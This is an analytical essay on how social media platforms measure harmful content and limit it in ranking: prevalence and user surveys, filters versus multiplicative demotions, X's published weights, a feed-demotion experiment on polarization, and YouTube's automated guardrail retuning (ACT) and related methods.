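Participants in the 2024 workshop on non-engagement signals expected generative AI to make labelling cheaper and more comprehensive. Meta now uses generative AI for labelling. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that Meta's AI systems found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits this fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

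In March 2026 Meta also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. This makes the fall harder to interpret, because a change in labelling could account for part of it. More generally, using similar models for enforcement and measurement risks understating prevalence. In the earlier example, the 100 harmful views that remained after enforcement were the ones the classifier could not recognize. A second model with the same weaknesses would miss them too, and measured prevalence would be close to zero. Human ratings of a random subset would reveal the problem, if the reviewers did not see the model's label first.

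### What people report about their week

Prevalence is an average over views, so it does not show how many users are affected. Suppose each user sees 100 items a day and 0.1% of views are harmful. If the harmful views are spread at random, about half of all users see at least one in a week. If they all go to 1% of users, a tenth of what those users see is harmful.

User-level surveys count the people who report harmful experiences. Meta's Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) measured the percentage of Facebook and Instagram users who reported having each of these experiences in the previous seven days: bullying and harassment, nudity, misinformation, inflammatory material, impersonation, and links to pages with too many advertisements.

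Such surveys can detect harm that a classifier misses even when it applies the rules correctly. Whether a comment feels like harassment may depend on who wrote it and what else is happening in the reader's life, which the text doesn't show. Surveys can also record how bad an experience was, which a count of incidents would miss. Cunningham and colleagues note that in a 2020 comparison with a holdout group, Instagram found that recent product changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but had not made it less common.

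TRIPS answers rely on memory, and respondents may understand "bullying" or "misinformation" differently from the company. The answers also can't be traced to particular items, so TRIPS cannot supply hᵢ. A company can use TRIPS to judge a ranking change tested on many people, but not to decide which of two posts to show.

### Asking about one item

An item-level survey asks a user about something they have just seen, for example whether a video was worth their time. The platform chooses the users and items at random, so the answers don't come mainly from the small group of people who like, comment and complain the most. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 YouTube was testing them to identify "AI slop".

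Users answer survey questions about very few of the items they view, so platforms train models to predict their answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, although some models do better. At that level, predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. If both followed a normal distribution, an item with an above-average prediction would get an above-average answer only 56% of the time. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may do badly on politics.

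A weak prediction can still have a noticeable effect over millions of ranking decisions. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether people would say a post was "worth your time" in its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The survey did not ask about accuracy, but misinformation was apparently common enough among the posts people considered a waste of time that the ranking reduced it anyway. One short test on political content does not show that the same question would work against other harms.

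The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" also got different answers. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good items from very good ones. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with a scale that starts at "not good" and has four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

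### Retentive Relevance

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a survey question that researchers at Meta meant to predict whether people come back to the platform. Users rate how likely they are to return "to view more posts like this". The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones that users had skipped. To correct for people who ignored the survey, the team weighted the answers by factors such as age, region and activity on the platform.

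It then tested whether the answer helped predict if a user would watch videos on the platform the next day. A model that used past behaviour and other data, but no survey answer, was right 78% of the time. Adding the new answer raised this to 83%, while adding answers to "worth your time" made no difference. For users with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

In the live system, a second model predicts the answer for each user and video. The system boosts videos whose predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76, demotes those below 0.38 by an amount that grows with the shortfall, and leaves other scores unchanged. The team set the lower threshold so that 60% of the videos below it would be ones the user rated negatively. The team excluded neutral answers, so about 40% of demotions would go to videos the user would have rated positively.

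In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excludes zero. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that this kind of ranking aligns growth, user experience and content quality, but the evidence for that is limited. Their results table lists only the statistically significant changes, and the effect on retention was far smaller than might be expected from the accuracy figures, which were based on users' real answers, whereas the live system had only predictions.

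The measure is also a flawed sign of wellbeing, because someone who uses the app compulsively could truthfully answer that they are very likely to return for more of the same. The fall in reports suggests that the change removed some unwanted videos, but this question, like any other predictor of retention, will not identify harmful videos that people want.

### Reports and other negative feedback

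Reports, hides and "not interested" taps concern a specific item and take the platform almost no effort to collect. They can predict an item's quality about as well as likes and comments do. However, they are voluntary, and few users give them. A Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

Some users report posts to hurt an opponent or promote a cause. Platforms respond by capping the effect of reports or giving each user a trust score, which they also use to detect coordinated campaigns. YouTube seldom acts on ordinary users' flags. It gives priority to the more reliable flags from trained government agencies and non-governmental organizations, but those flags accounted for only 0.62% of the videos it removed in early 2025.

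The number of reports also depends on the app's design. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with changes such as making them easier to find. A platform that hid its report button would get fewer reports without making anyone safer. And people rarely report false claims they believe.

### Harm that depends on quantity

All of these instruments except the user-level survey assess items one at a time, so they miss harm that builds up over many items, as it can with diet videos. A reviewer will usually label a diet video harmless because it breaks no rule, even if it is the fiftieth a user has seen that week.

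Suppose diet videos get 2,000 views in a week. In one case 1,000 people watch two each, and in the other 20 people watch 100 each. If the harm to each person equals the square of the number they watch, the total harm is 4,000 units in the first case and 200,000 in the second. Prevalence is the same in both cases, and it is zero if reviewers label every video harmless.

Item-level surveys also miss harm that builds up across recommendations. A user may find each video worth their time and still regret spending the evening watching them. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question measures the value of a single recommendation, not the sequence. To measure this kind of harm, a platform has to count what each person has seen over time and have categories for material that breaks no rule.

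Companies have much of the data needed to measure harm and wellbeing. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the risk assessments that Snap and YouTube published under European law with internal documents from American lawsuits. It found that both companies hold detailed records of behaviour and users' own accounts of their experiences, but that the published assessments lack the figures needed to tell whether features such as break reminders reduce compulsive use. Internal messages suggest that YouTube had not evaluated whether its screen-time reminders help people manage their use.

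### When a measure becomes a target

A measure tends to become less reliable once people or systems optimize for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. This can happen even when nobody is gaming the measure. Suppose every candidate item has a 5% probability of harm, but the model estimates 2% for half of them and 8% for the other half. If the items are equally engaging, a harm penalty will fill the feed with the 2% group, whose risk the model underestimates. The predicted rate of harmful views is then 2%, which appears to meet a 3% ceiling, but the true rate is still 5%.

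Creators make this worse when they learn what the classifier detects and adjust their posts to avoid it. Companies can also choose a measure to suit a purpose. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" as a survey question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Such a question can give a demotion more legitimacy, since users appear to have asked for it, but the answers are not independent evidence that the demotion was right.

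The usual safeguard is to evaluate the system on data it did not use for ranking. This data is a human-rated sample for a classifier and new survey answers for a model that predicts survey answers. In the example above, reviewers who rated a random sample of the feed would find the 5%.

The main objection to measuring wellbeing directly, rather than through proxies, is that general wellbeing scores seldom move enough in an experiment to show whether a ranking change helped. A company that relied on them would have almost nothing to guide its decisions. One platform at the workshop reported that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce the unwanted contact teenagers received from strangers, but found it very hard to raise their general wellbeing.

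This is a good argument for using narrow measures as constraints, because a company can enforce a limit only on something its actions can change. It does not show that the change matters to users. If a platform increases the penalty on nudity, fewer people will report seeing nudity, almost by definition, but users may be no better off. Another platform suggested surveys about a whole session as a compromise. YouTube has used a similar survey to ask whether that day's homepage had too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Ratings of individual videos would not reveal these complaints about the mix.

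## Filters and demotions in the ranking score

After estimating how likely each item is to be harmful, a platform usually applies an eligibility filter or a demotion. An eligibility filter bars an item from recommendations if its estimate passes a threshold. A demotion keeps the item eligible but lowers its ranking score, so a demoted item can still reach the top of a feed if its predicted engagement is high enough.

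### Setting a filter's threshold

Suppose a platform has 100,000 candidate videos, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier with calibrated scores. The last column shows how many more harmless videos the filter bars for each additional harmful one, compared with the row above.

| Bar videos scored above | Harmful videos barred | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos barred | Harmless per additional harmful |
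|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 380 | 620 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 620 | 380 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 770 | 230 | 180 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 910 | 90 | 440 | 1.86 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 bars 240 more harmful videos and 60 more harmless ones, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 bars 140 more harmful videos and 260 more harmless ones. Two-thirds of all the videos barred at 0.2 are still harmful, so a company that looked only at overall precision would not notice that the last reduction barred mostly harmless videos.

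The best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Let c be the damage from recommending a harmful video and w the damage from wrongly barring a harmless one. Barring a video that has probability p of being harmful is worthwhile if p × c > (1 − p) × w, which rearranges to p > w ÷ (w + c). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If recommending a harmful video is four times as bad, it should be 0.2. The same reasoning supports X's stricter checks on posts from strangers, because wrongly barring one of those posts does less damage.

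Instagram also filters some material from recommendations that it allows on the platform. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that the app makes some sensationalist or misleading content ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement it attracts. The recommendation guidelines that Facebook and Instagram published in 2020 also cover sexually suggestive posts, promotion of vaping products, exaggerated health claims and clickbait. These guidelines apply to suggestions from accounts a person does not follow, so an account's followers can still see its posts.

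Facebook relies more on demotion for posts from friends and followed pages. According to Meta, the signals it uses to find problematic posts include the likelihood of nudity or graphic violence, fact-checkers' ratings and the number of confirmed violations on the author's account. The "Reduce" setting lets users adjust how strongly Facebook demotes such posts in their feeds.

### Subtracting from a score or multiplying it

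A demotion can be additive or multiplicative. An additive demotion subtracts an amount such as λh from the score, where h is the predicted harm and λ is its weight. A multiplicative demotion multiplies the score by a factor m between 0 and 1. For example, to outrank an unflagged post with a score of 2, a flagged post needs an original score above 5 if the system subtracts 3 from flagged posts' scores, or above 4 if it halves them.

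| Flagged post's original score | After subtracting 3 | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 |

With an original score of 4.5, the flagged post ranks below its rival if the penalty subtracts 3, but above it if the penalty halves the score. With an original score of 10, it ranks above the rival under either penalty. In general, it ranks above a rival with score r if its original score is above r + 3 under subtraction, or above 2r under halving. Subtraction is therefore stricter when r is below 3, and halving is stricter when r is above 3. Neither penalty guarantees that a very engaging post will rank below its rivals, which matters because, as Zuckerberg observed, posts tend to attract more engagement as they approach the limit of what a platform allows.

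Applying the same penalty per expected harmful view to every post gives the most engaging feed for whatever level of harm results. A multiplier generally does not, because the amount it removes from a post's score depends on engagement. Suppose two posts each have a 10% chance of causing harm, and one has a score of 1 and the other a score of 10. Halving the scores removes 0.5 from the first and 5 from the second, which amounts to penalties of 5 and 50 per expected harmful view for the same predicted harm. One argument for multiplying is that a very engaging post also spreads further through resharing, which an estimate of harm per view leaves out.

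Multiplication also fails to demote a post when its score is negative, since halving −2 gives −1 and raises the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how X's August 2026 code avoids this by mapping negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, keeping them in order, before applying its multipliers.

A factor of 0.5 halves a post's score, but its effect on how many people see the post depends on the scores of competing posts. A post that scores 10 stays in first place after halving if the next-highest post scores 4, but falls below fifty others if they score between 6 and 9. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about boosts in Twitter's 2023 code, which multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Only the company could know how the boosts affected reach, and only if it had run an experiment.

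### Stacked, capped and expiring demotions

Platforms often apply several multipliers to one post's score. X multiplies the score of the third post from the same author by 0.4375, and by a further 0.75 if the user does not follow that author, which leaves about 33% of the original score. Three demotions that each halve the score leave 12.5%. This makes sense if each demotion addresses a different problem, but a single misleading headline may trigger both a clickbait demotion and a low-quality demotion, which penalizes the post twice for the same fault.

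A cap on the total demotion limits such double counting. If a post always keeps at least 25% of its score, two halvings bring it to that minimum and a third has no effect. The demotion then gives the author of a post with two faults no reason to avoid a third. Under this cap, a flagged post also always ranks above an unflagged one if its original score is more than four times as high.

Boosts can cancel demotions. Under the 2023 multipliers, a paying subscriber's flagged post, with its score doubled for the subscription and halved for the flag, would rank level with an equally engaging, unflagged post from a non-subscriber. A company that wants a demotion to hold regardless of boosts has to apply a filter or limit the boosted score.

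Some demotions fade. Facebook's "Show less" button temporarily lowers the scores of a post and similar ones. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, describes a factor in an older version of X's code that lowered the scores of authors about whom a user had given negative feedback. The factor started at 0.2 and rose in a straight line to 1 over 140 days. At 0.2, an author's posts had to be five times as engaging as their rivals to rank equally with them. By day 70, when the factor was 0.6, they had to be only 1.7 times as engaging. This is a weaker penalty than removing the author from the feed, which is how ernests describes it.

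### Borderline videos on YouTube

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of videos that came close to breaking its rules and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of the September 11 attacks. It estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of videos. Human raters judged sample videos, and the company trained a classifier on their judgments. The videos stayed on the platform, where people could still find them through search and subscriptions.

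That December, YouTube claimed that Americans were spending 70% less time on average watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. It credited more than 30 changes made over the year. The figure covers only viewing that came from these recommendations. If they had accounted for 40% of all borderline viewing and nothing else had changed, total borderline viewing would have fallen by 28%. YouTube also defined the category itself and did not publish the actual viewing times, so outsiders could not tell how much viewing remained or how much of the fall came from the new limits.

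### Political posts on Facebook

In 2021 Facebook removed all the weight its ranking gave to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It had reason to treat these posts differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite leaked company analyses in which highly engaging political and health posts were of low quality, and a press investigation that found that half of the most-engaged-with Facebook posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop also modified their ranking for political and health content.

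This change sets some of the positive weights in the value function to zero, so it is neither a filter nor a penalty. The example below uses invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 each for a comment and a share.

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of comment | Chance of share | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 2% | 5% | 4% | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Political explainer | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
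| Family photo | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The explainer now ranks above the angry post, and Facebook needs only a classifier that recognizes politics, without having to judge whether either post is harmful. But the explainer also falls from just below the family photo to a sixth of the photo's score. Unless the company raises the remaining weights for political posts, it demotes politics as a whole. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would treat political posts from people and pages a user follows more like any other content, and rank them partly on signals such as likes and views.

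Meta also lists how likely a user is to hide a post among the predictions Facebook uses in ranking. Demoting posts based on that prediction would not require defining politics, but it would affect a post only in the feeds of people likely to object to it.

### The weight of a report on X

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study that reuses the published weights, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the negative weights. The figures in the August 2026 column come from Antipov.

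| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Milder negative feedback | −74 | −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute, −31.2 for a block |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Under the 2023 weights, a predicted 0.1% chance of a report took 0.369 off a post's score. Because a like had a weight of 0.5, this cancelled a gain of about 74 percentage points in the chance of a like. In August 2026, the same chance of a report cancelled a gain of about 47 points.

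By that comparison, X weakened the penalty, but it became stronger relative to replies. In 2023, a 0.1% chance of a report cancelled a gain of 2.7 percentage points in the chance of a reply. In August 2026, it cancelled a gain of 4.7 points. The prediction model also changed between the two releases, so even these ratios may not be comparable.

The 2023 penalty for reports was weak against posts that started arguments. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply had a weight of 75 if the post's author responded to it, compared with 1 for a repost. Raising the chance of such an exchange by half a percentage point was therefore enough to offset a 0.1% chance of a report, and a provocative post could easily do that.

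The penalty also depends on the viewer. Suppose a user who finds a post hateful has a 1% chance of reporting it, while a user who agrees with it has a 0.001% chance. With the August weight, the post's score drops by 2.34 in the first user's feed and by about 0.002 in the second's. Weights on reports can spare people posts they object to, but they do almost nothing about harmful posts that their audience welcomes. To limit those posts, a platform needs a harm estimate that does not depend on the viewer's reaction.

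### What X discloses and withholds

X's releases became more informative over 2026. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted that the January version omitted the exact weight on reports. In May, X said it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, or rules of thumb, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. However, the August configuration contained hand-set multipliers for repeated authors and strangers' posts.

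The August release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger and added the visibility filters, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code that trains and runs the ranking model. X's product head, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted by Slashdot that outsiders could run some of the systems. These runs use synthetic data and smaller configurations, so outsiders can test how the ranking machinery works but cannot reproduce a real person's feed.

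Published filter code is also of limited use without the models that supply its labels. In their audit of the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to its inputs. They found 13 points where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. They sorted components into four classes:

- fully inspectable, with both the logic and its settings in the release
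- dependent on settings held elsewhere
- visible only as a call to an outside service
- mentioned only by name

The components that decide how posts are filtered and ranked fell into the last two classes. Even the factor of 0.75 for strangers' posts was a default that X could override in production. The August release has since supplied the working weights and much of the filter code, but readers still cannot tell from a rule such as "drop posts labelled as spam" whether the labels are right.

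### Demoting partisan animosity

Outside researchers have tested a demotion on X without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server for re-ranking, which added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

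A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw during three days without intervention. For the next seven days, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and left a control group's feeds unchanged. A parallel experiment added such posts to some participants' feeds. The study was completed by 1,256 people, 727 of them in the reduction experiment.

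The demotion cut exposure to polarizing posts by 91%. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding polarizing posts made feelings 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the improvement is about the size of three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties.

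In-feed surveys showed that the demotion reduced anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, also on scales from 0 to 100. Both effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The study did not follow participants further, so it is unknown whether the warmer feelings lasted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement, but their data are not precise enough to support their conclusion that any effect would be small. People liked 4.15% of posts in the treatment group and 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46% and 0.74% respectively. Real differences of that size would matter a great deal to a company. However, polarizing posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, so replacing polarizing posts with moderate ones might reduce engagement only slightly. A week is also too short to determine the long-term effect,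 since Facebook users with fewer quality terms in their ranking were more active after a month but less active after two years.

The experiment is good evidence that a strong demotion can affect how people feel about political opponents. Halving the scores of polarizing posts would reduce exposure by less, and the study did not test the effect of a milder demotion. The participants were also partisans who saw a fair amount of politics and used X through a desktop browser, so the average user might respond less.

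### Opacity, viewpoint and small creators

One objection to demotion is that it is secret. Authors can usually see when a platform removes a post, but a demoted post stays on their profile while its audience shrinks, which users call "shadowbanning". Meta says it deliberately limits what it reveals about the signals behind demotions so that bad actors cannot exploit them. Publishing such details does change behaviour. Social Media Today relayed a reading of X's August weights as a guide to what people should post. But the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that the risk of gaming does not justify secrecy in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it.

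Telling authors what happened to their own posts reveals less than publishing the classifier would. In August 2026, X began testing "Under the Hood", a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. In September, Washenko (2026) reported in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that the tool also covers legal restrictions. Such a summary can confirm that a limit exists, but not what in a post triggered it.

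Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that many conservatives felt restricted under Twitter's earlier management, while critics of Elon Musk now accuse X of favouring his views. The institute doubts that publishing part of the code will settle the dispute over political bias. Readers can check the code to see whether a rule mentions party, but a classifier may still make more mistakes about one side's posts. Finding out would require a sample of posts from both sides, labelled by raters whom both sides trust.

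Arcamona and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as quality and expertise, and that human curators would not resolve this. A platform could avoid judging viewpoints by looking at who engages with a post. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side. A platform could demote posts that lack such engagement, though this risks demoting sound but unpopular opinions. In the experiment on X, the demotion's effect on readers did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but this does not establish that the classifier treated authors from both parties equally.

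Mistakes hurt small creators most because they depend more on recommendations. If 90% of a newcomer's views come from strangers and 30% of an established author's do, a wrongly applied eligibility filter removes three times as large a share of the newcomer's views. X's code includes a partial remedy that can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed. The visibility check can still drop the post afterward.

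X also tries to keep organized groups from reducing an author's reach through mass reporting. According to Antipov, a report counts towards ranking only if the reporter saw the post in their home feed, and it mainly affects recommendations to people whose behaviour is similar to the reporter's. Reports may still influence moderation outside the ranking formula.

In January 2025 Meta said that it had been demoting too much content that its systems predicted might break the rules. It said it was removing most of these demotions and would require greater confidence for the rest. In the example at the start of this section, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would spare 160 harmless videos but let 390 more harmful ones through.

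## Keeping guardrails satisfied when the system changes

A penalty weight that holds harm at the intended level today may not do so after the next update to the ranking system. Suppose a new engagement model doubles the predictions in the six-item example, so that items A to F score 20, 18, 16, 14, 11 and 10. With λ still at 30, the system now shows ABD instead of BDE, and expected harmful views rise from 0.03 to 0.23 even though no item has become more harmful. This happens because doubling every engagement score has the same effect as halving λ. Real updates are rarely this extreme, but a more accurate model tends to spread its predictions more widely, which makes any fixed penalty smaller by comparison.

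Google engineers describe the problem in two products. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Learned Ranking Function* that they often had to search for new weights on YouTube after adding a feature or changing a model's architecture. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *AgenticRecTune* that any structural change to the models for Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, invalidates the earlier settings. A company that frequently updates its models therefore has to keep retuning its weights or let its limits drift.

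### Automated Constraint Targeting

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube automates the retuning. Their method, Automated Constraint Targeting, treats each limit as a guardrail, a minimum level for a secondary metric, and solves

minimize ‖W‖² subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every i

W is a list of weights, one for each secondary metric, and ‖W‖² is the sum of their squares. Sᵢ(W) is the level of metric i when the system ranks with those weights, and εᵢ is the minimum level required. Setting all weights to zero gives the original ranking, so ACT searches for the smallest weights that meet every guardrail. A ceiling on harm can also be written as a minimum. For example, keeping harmful views below 0.1% means keeping harmless views above 99.9%.

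The process has four steps:

1. For a small share of requests, YouTube picks two videos at random from the candidates, shows them in prominent positions and records how users respond.
2. For each pair, ACT computes both videos' ranking scores under a trial set of weights. The video with the higher score wins, and the average of the metric among all winners is the estimate of Sᵢ(W). If the metric is the rate of likes, the estimate is the share of winners that users liked.
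3. ACT repeats this for a grid of possible weights and keeps the smallest ones that meet the guardrails.
4. It exports the finished ranking formula to the live system. The whole process runs again at regular intervals, such as daily.

The example below has four pairs of videos. In each pair, one video has a desirable property that the other lacks, and the weight w adds to the score of the video that has it.

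| Pair | Score of video without the property | Score of video with it | Video with it wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | always |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | w is above 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | w is above 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | w is above 6 |

The estimated share of videos with the property is 25% at w = 0, 50% at w = 2 and 75% at w = 4. If the guardrail is 50% and the grid contains only these three weights, ACT chooses 2. If a new model then triples every score, the scores in pair 2 become 15 and 12, a weight of 2 no longer changes the winner, and the share falls back to 25%. The next run detects this drop in the data and raises w to 4.

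The pairs have to be random because ordinary logs contain mostly videos the current ranking already favours, so they provide little evidence about what a different weight would promote. Shuffling the whole list would provide more information, but Chang and colleagues note that this can significantly degrade the user's experience. The estimate also requires a metric with a value for each video. A limit on how many diet videos one person sees in a week has no such value, so ACT could not enforce it in this form.

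ACT produces a separate formula for the production system and for each experimental version. If they all shared one formula, a new model might appear to raise satisfaction only because it lowered a secondary metric.

With many guardrails, the search takes a lot of computation. Ten possible values for each of four weights give 10,000 combinations. ACT can divide the metrics into small groups and search one group at a time. In production, YouTube puts each metric in its own group, which would cut the 10,000 combinations to 40. Chang and colleagues justify this by pointing to the low correlation between their metrics. When they reversed the order in which they tuned two of them, the weight for the first did not change. However, the published algorithm checks only the guardrails of the group it is tuning, so if two metrics conflict, tuning a later weight can push an earlier metric back below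 its minimum. The algorithm also doesn't specify what to do when nothing on the grid meets the guardrail.

### How close ACT came

To test the method, the team changed the production model in ways it knew would lower a secondary metric. It then ran live experiments with either a fixed weight chosen by a person or the weight from ACT. The figures show the change in each metric, with 95% confidence intervals.

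| Metric | Fixed weight | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| S₁, "a video property" | −13.40% (−13.44 to −13.35) | −2.25% (−2.32 to −2.18) |
| S₂, which governs the ranking of different formats | +0.39% (+0.34 to +0.44) | +0.03% (−0.06 to +0.11) |

ACT removed 83% of the drop in S₁ that occurred when the weight was left alone. But the remaining 2.25% drop is nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves the metric, and its confidence interval is far from zero, so ACT did not fully restore the guardrail.

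Errors in the offline estimate may explain the shortfall. Across 100 past experiments, the estimate for S₁ had a correlation of 0.82 with the change YouTube observed live, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation. Chang and colleagues don't report a correlation for S₂. Correlation doesn't show whether the estimate has the right size. An estimate that was consistently twice the true change could have the same correlation, and ACT would then stop halfway.

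The S₂ result is odd because the metric rose in a version the team had built to lower it. A guardrail that sets a minimum would not make ACT reverse a rise, unless the fixed weight was larger than the guardrail required and ACT set a smaller one. Alternatively, a rise in S₂ may be undesirable, and the sign in the results may follow a different convention. The paper does not explain the result, so only S₁ is clear evidence that ACT can repair a drop.

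Neither metric is identified as a harm. ACT could in principle enforce a ceiling on harmful views, but it would need many more random pairs if the harms were rare. If 0.1% of winners were harmful, 100,000 pairs would yield about 100 harmful winners, and chance alone would typically move that count by 10%.

The results also don't show how much the correction reduced satisfaction, the primary metric. If there is one guardrail and the original score is the best available prediction of satisfaction, the smallest weight that satisfies the guardrail also reduces satisfaction the least, since a larger penalty can only move the ranking further from the best one. With several interacting weights, the smallest sufficient weights may not reduce satisfaction the least. The size of a weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies, so measuring watch time in hours instead of minutes makes its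 weight 60 times larger without changing the ranking. Minimizing the sum of squared weights would then favor changing other weights, even if using the watch-time weight reduced satisfaction less.

When the original ranking already meets a guardrail, ACT sets that guardrail's weight to zero. Chang and colleagues say this avoids unnecessary adjustment, which is probably true for a metric such as the mix of formats. But for harm, it means users lose any improvement beyond the minimum, as they do under the average ceiling when content becomes safer.

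### Three other ways to choose the weights

**Learned Ranking Function.** ACT's predecessor at YouTube already updated its weights automatically. The system trains a small model to predict how much long-term satisfaction a click on each video would add, compared with the user leaving the page. It makes similar predictions for the secondary objectives and combines them all in a weighted sum. During training it chooses the weights by solving

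minimize the average of Σ(wᵢRᵢ)² subject to corrᵢ ≥ αᵢ for every i

Rᵢ is the predicted gain in secondary objective i, and corrᵢ is the correlation between the combined score and the actual reward from users on videos that the system promoted at random. Because wᵢRᵢ is the amount objective i adds to the score, a change of units makes no difference. This avoids one weakness of ACT. However, a large change in scores can still do no damage if the order stays the same, and a small change can do a lot.

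Wu and colleagues report that the same architecture change moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before they introduced the constraint and by 1.46% afterwards. The secondary objectives are again unnamed. But a correlation is a poor substitute for an upper limit on a metric, because it would stay the same if the reward from every video halved. ACT estimates the level of the metric itself, so it is better suited to limiting harm.

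Ding, Tang and colleagues at Kuaishou argue in *PASTO* (2021) that a platform with several goals should not use one set of weights for every request. PASTO instead picks a set of weights at random for each request, so that a set that raises likes can make up for one that lowers them. The 90/10 mixture of lists in the six-item example uses the same idea, and in both cases the limits hold only on average.

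PASTO learns the proportions by trying settings on live traffic and shifting probability towards those that do well. It subtracts a penalty from the objective if a guardrail metric falls below its threshold, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. In a live test the primary metric was watch time, and the guardrails were likes and shares.

| Version | Watch time | Likes | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
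| Best single setting | +0.42% | −1.67% | −1.31% |
| PASTO's mixture | +0.64% | +0.33% | +0.54% |

All three engagement metrics rose under the mixture, because some of its settings increased likes and shares. The stated aim of the guardrails was to keep likes and shares from dropping while the system optimized the third metric, but the team set the threshold at −2.0%, so the best single setting also passed. PASTO weights all its past observations equally, so the longer it runs, the more slowly it responds to a change in the system.

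*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with no guardrails. ShareChat, an Indian social media company, had been retuning by hand the weights on nine predicted behaviours, including likes, shares and ending a session. The researchers randomized the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks and used the data to estimate how other weights would have performed. They then chose the weights whose estimate had the highest lower confidence bound, to avoid picking weights that only looked good by chance in sparse data.

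The target was a composite metric that the team designed to detect changes in growth and retention with less noise. In a two-week test with 6.4 million users, this metric and the number of heavy users rose, but retention did not clearly change (−0.05% to +0.07%). On a second platform, retention rose by 0.01% to 0.25% and time spent by 0.08% to 1.14%. Like any ranking for retention, this method does not limit harmful content that keeps users coming back.

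| Method | What it maximizes | What it constrains | Does a constraint concern harm? | Response to system changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
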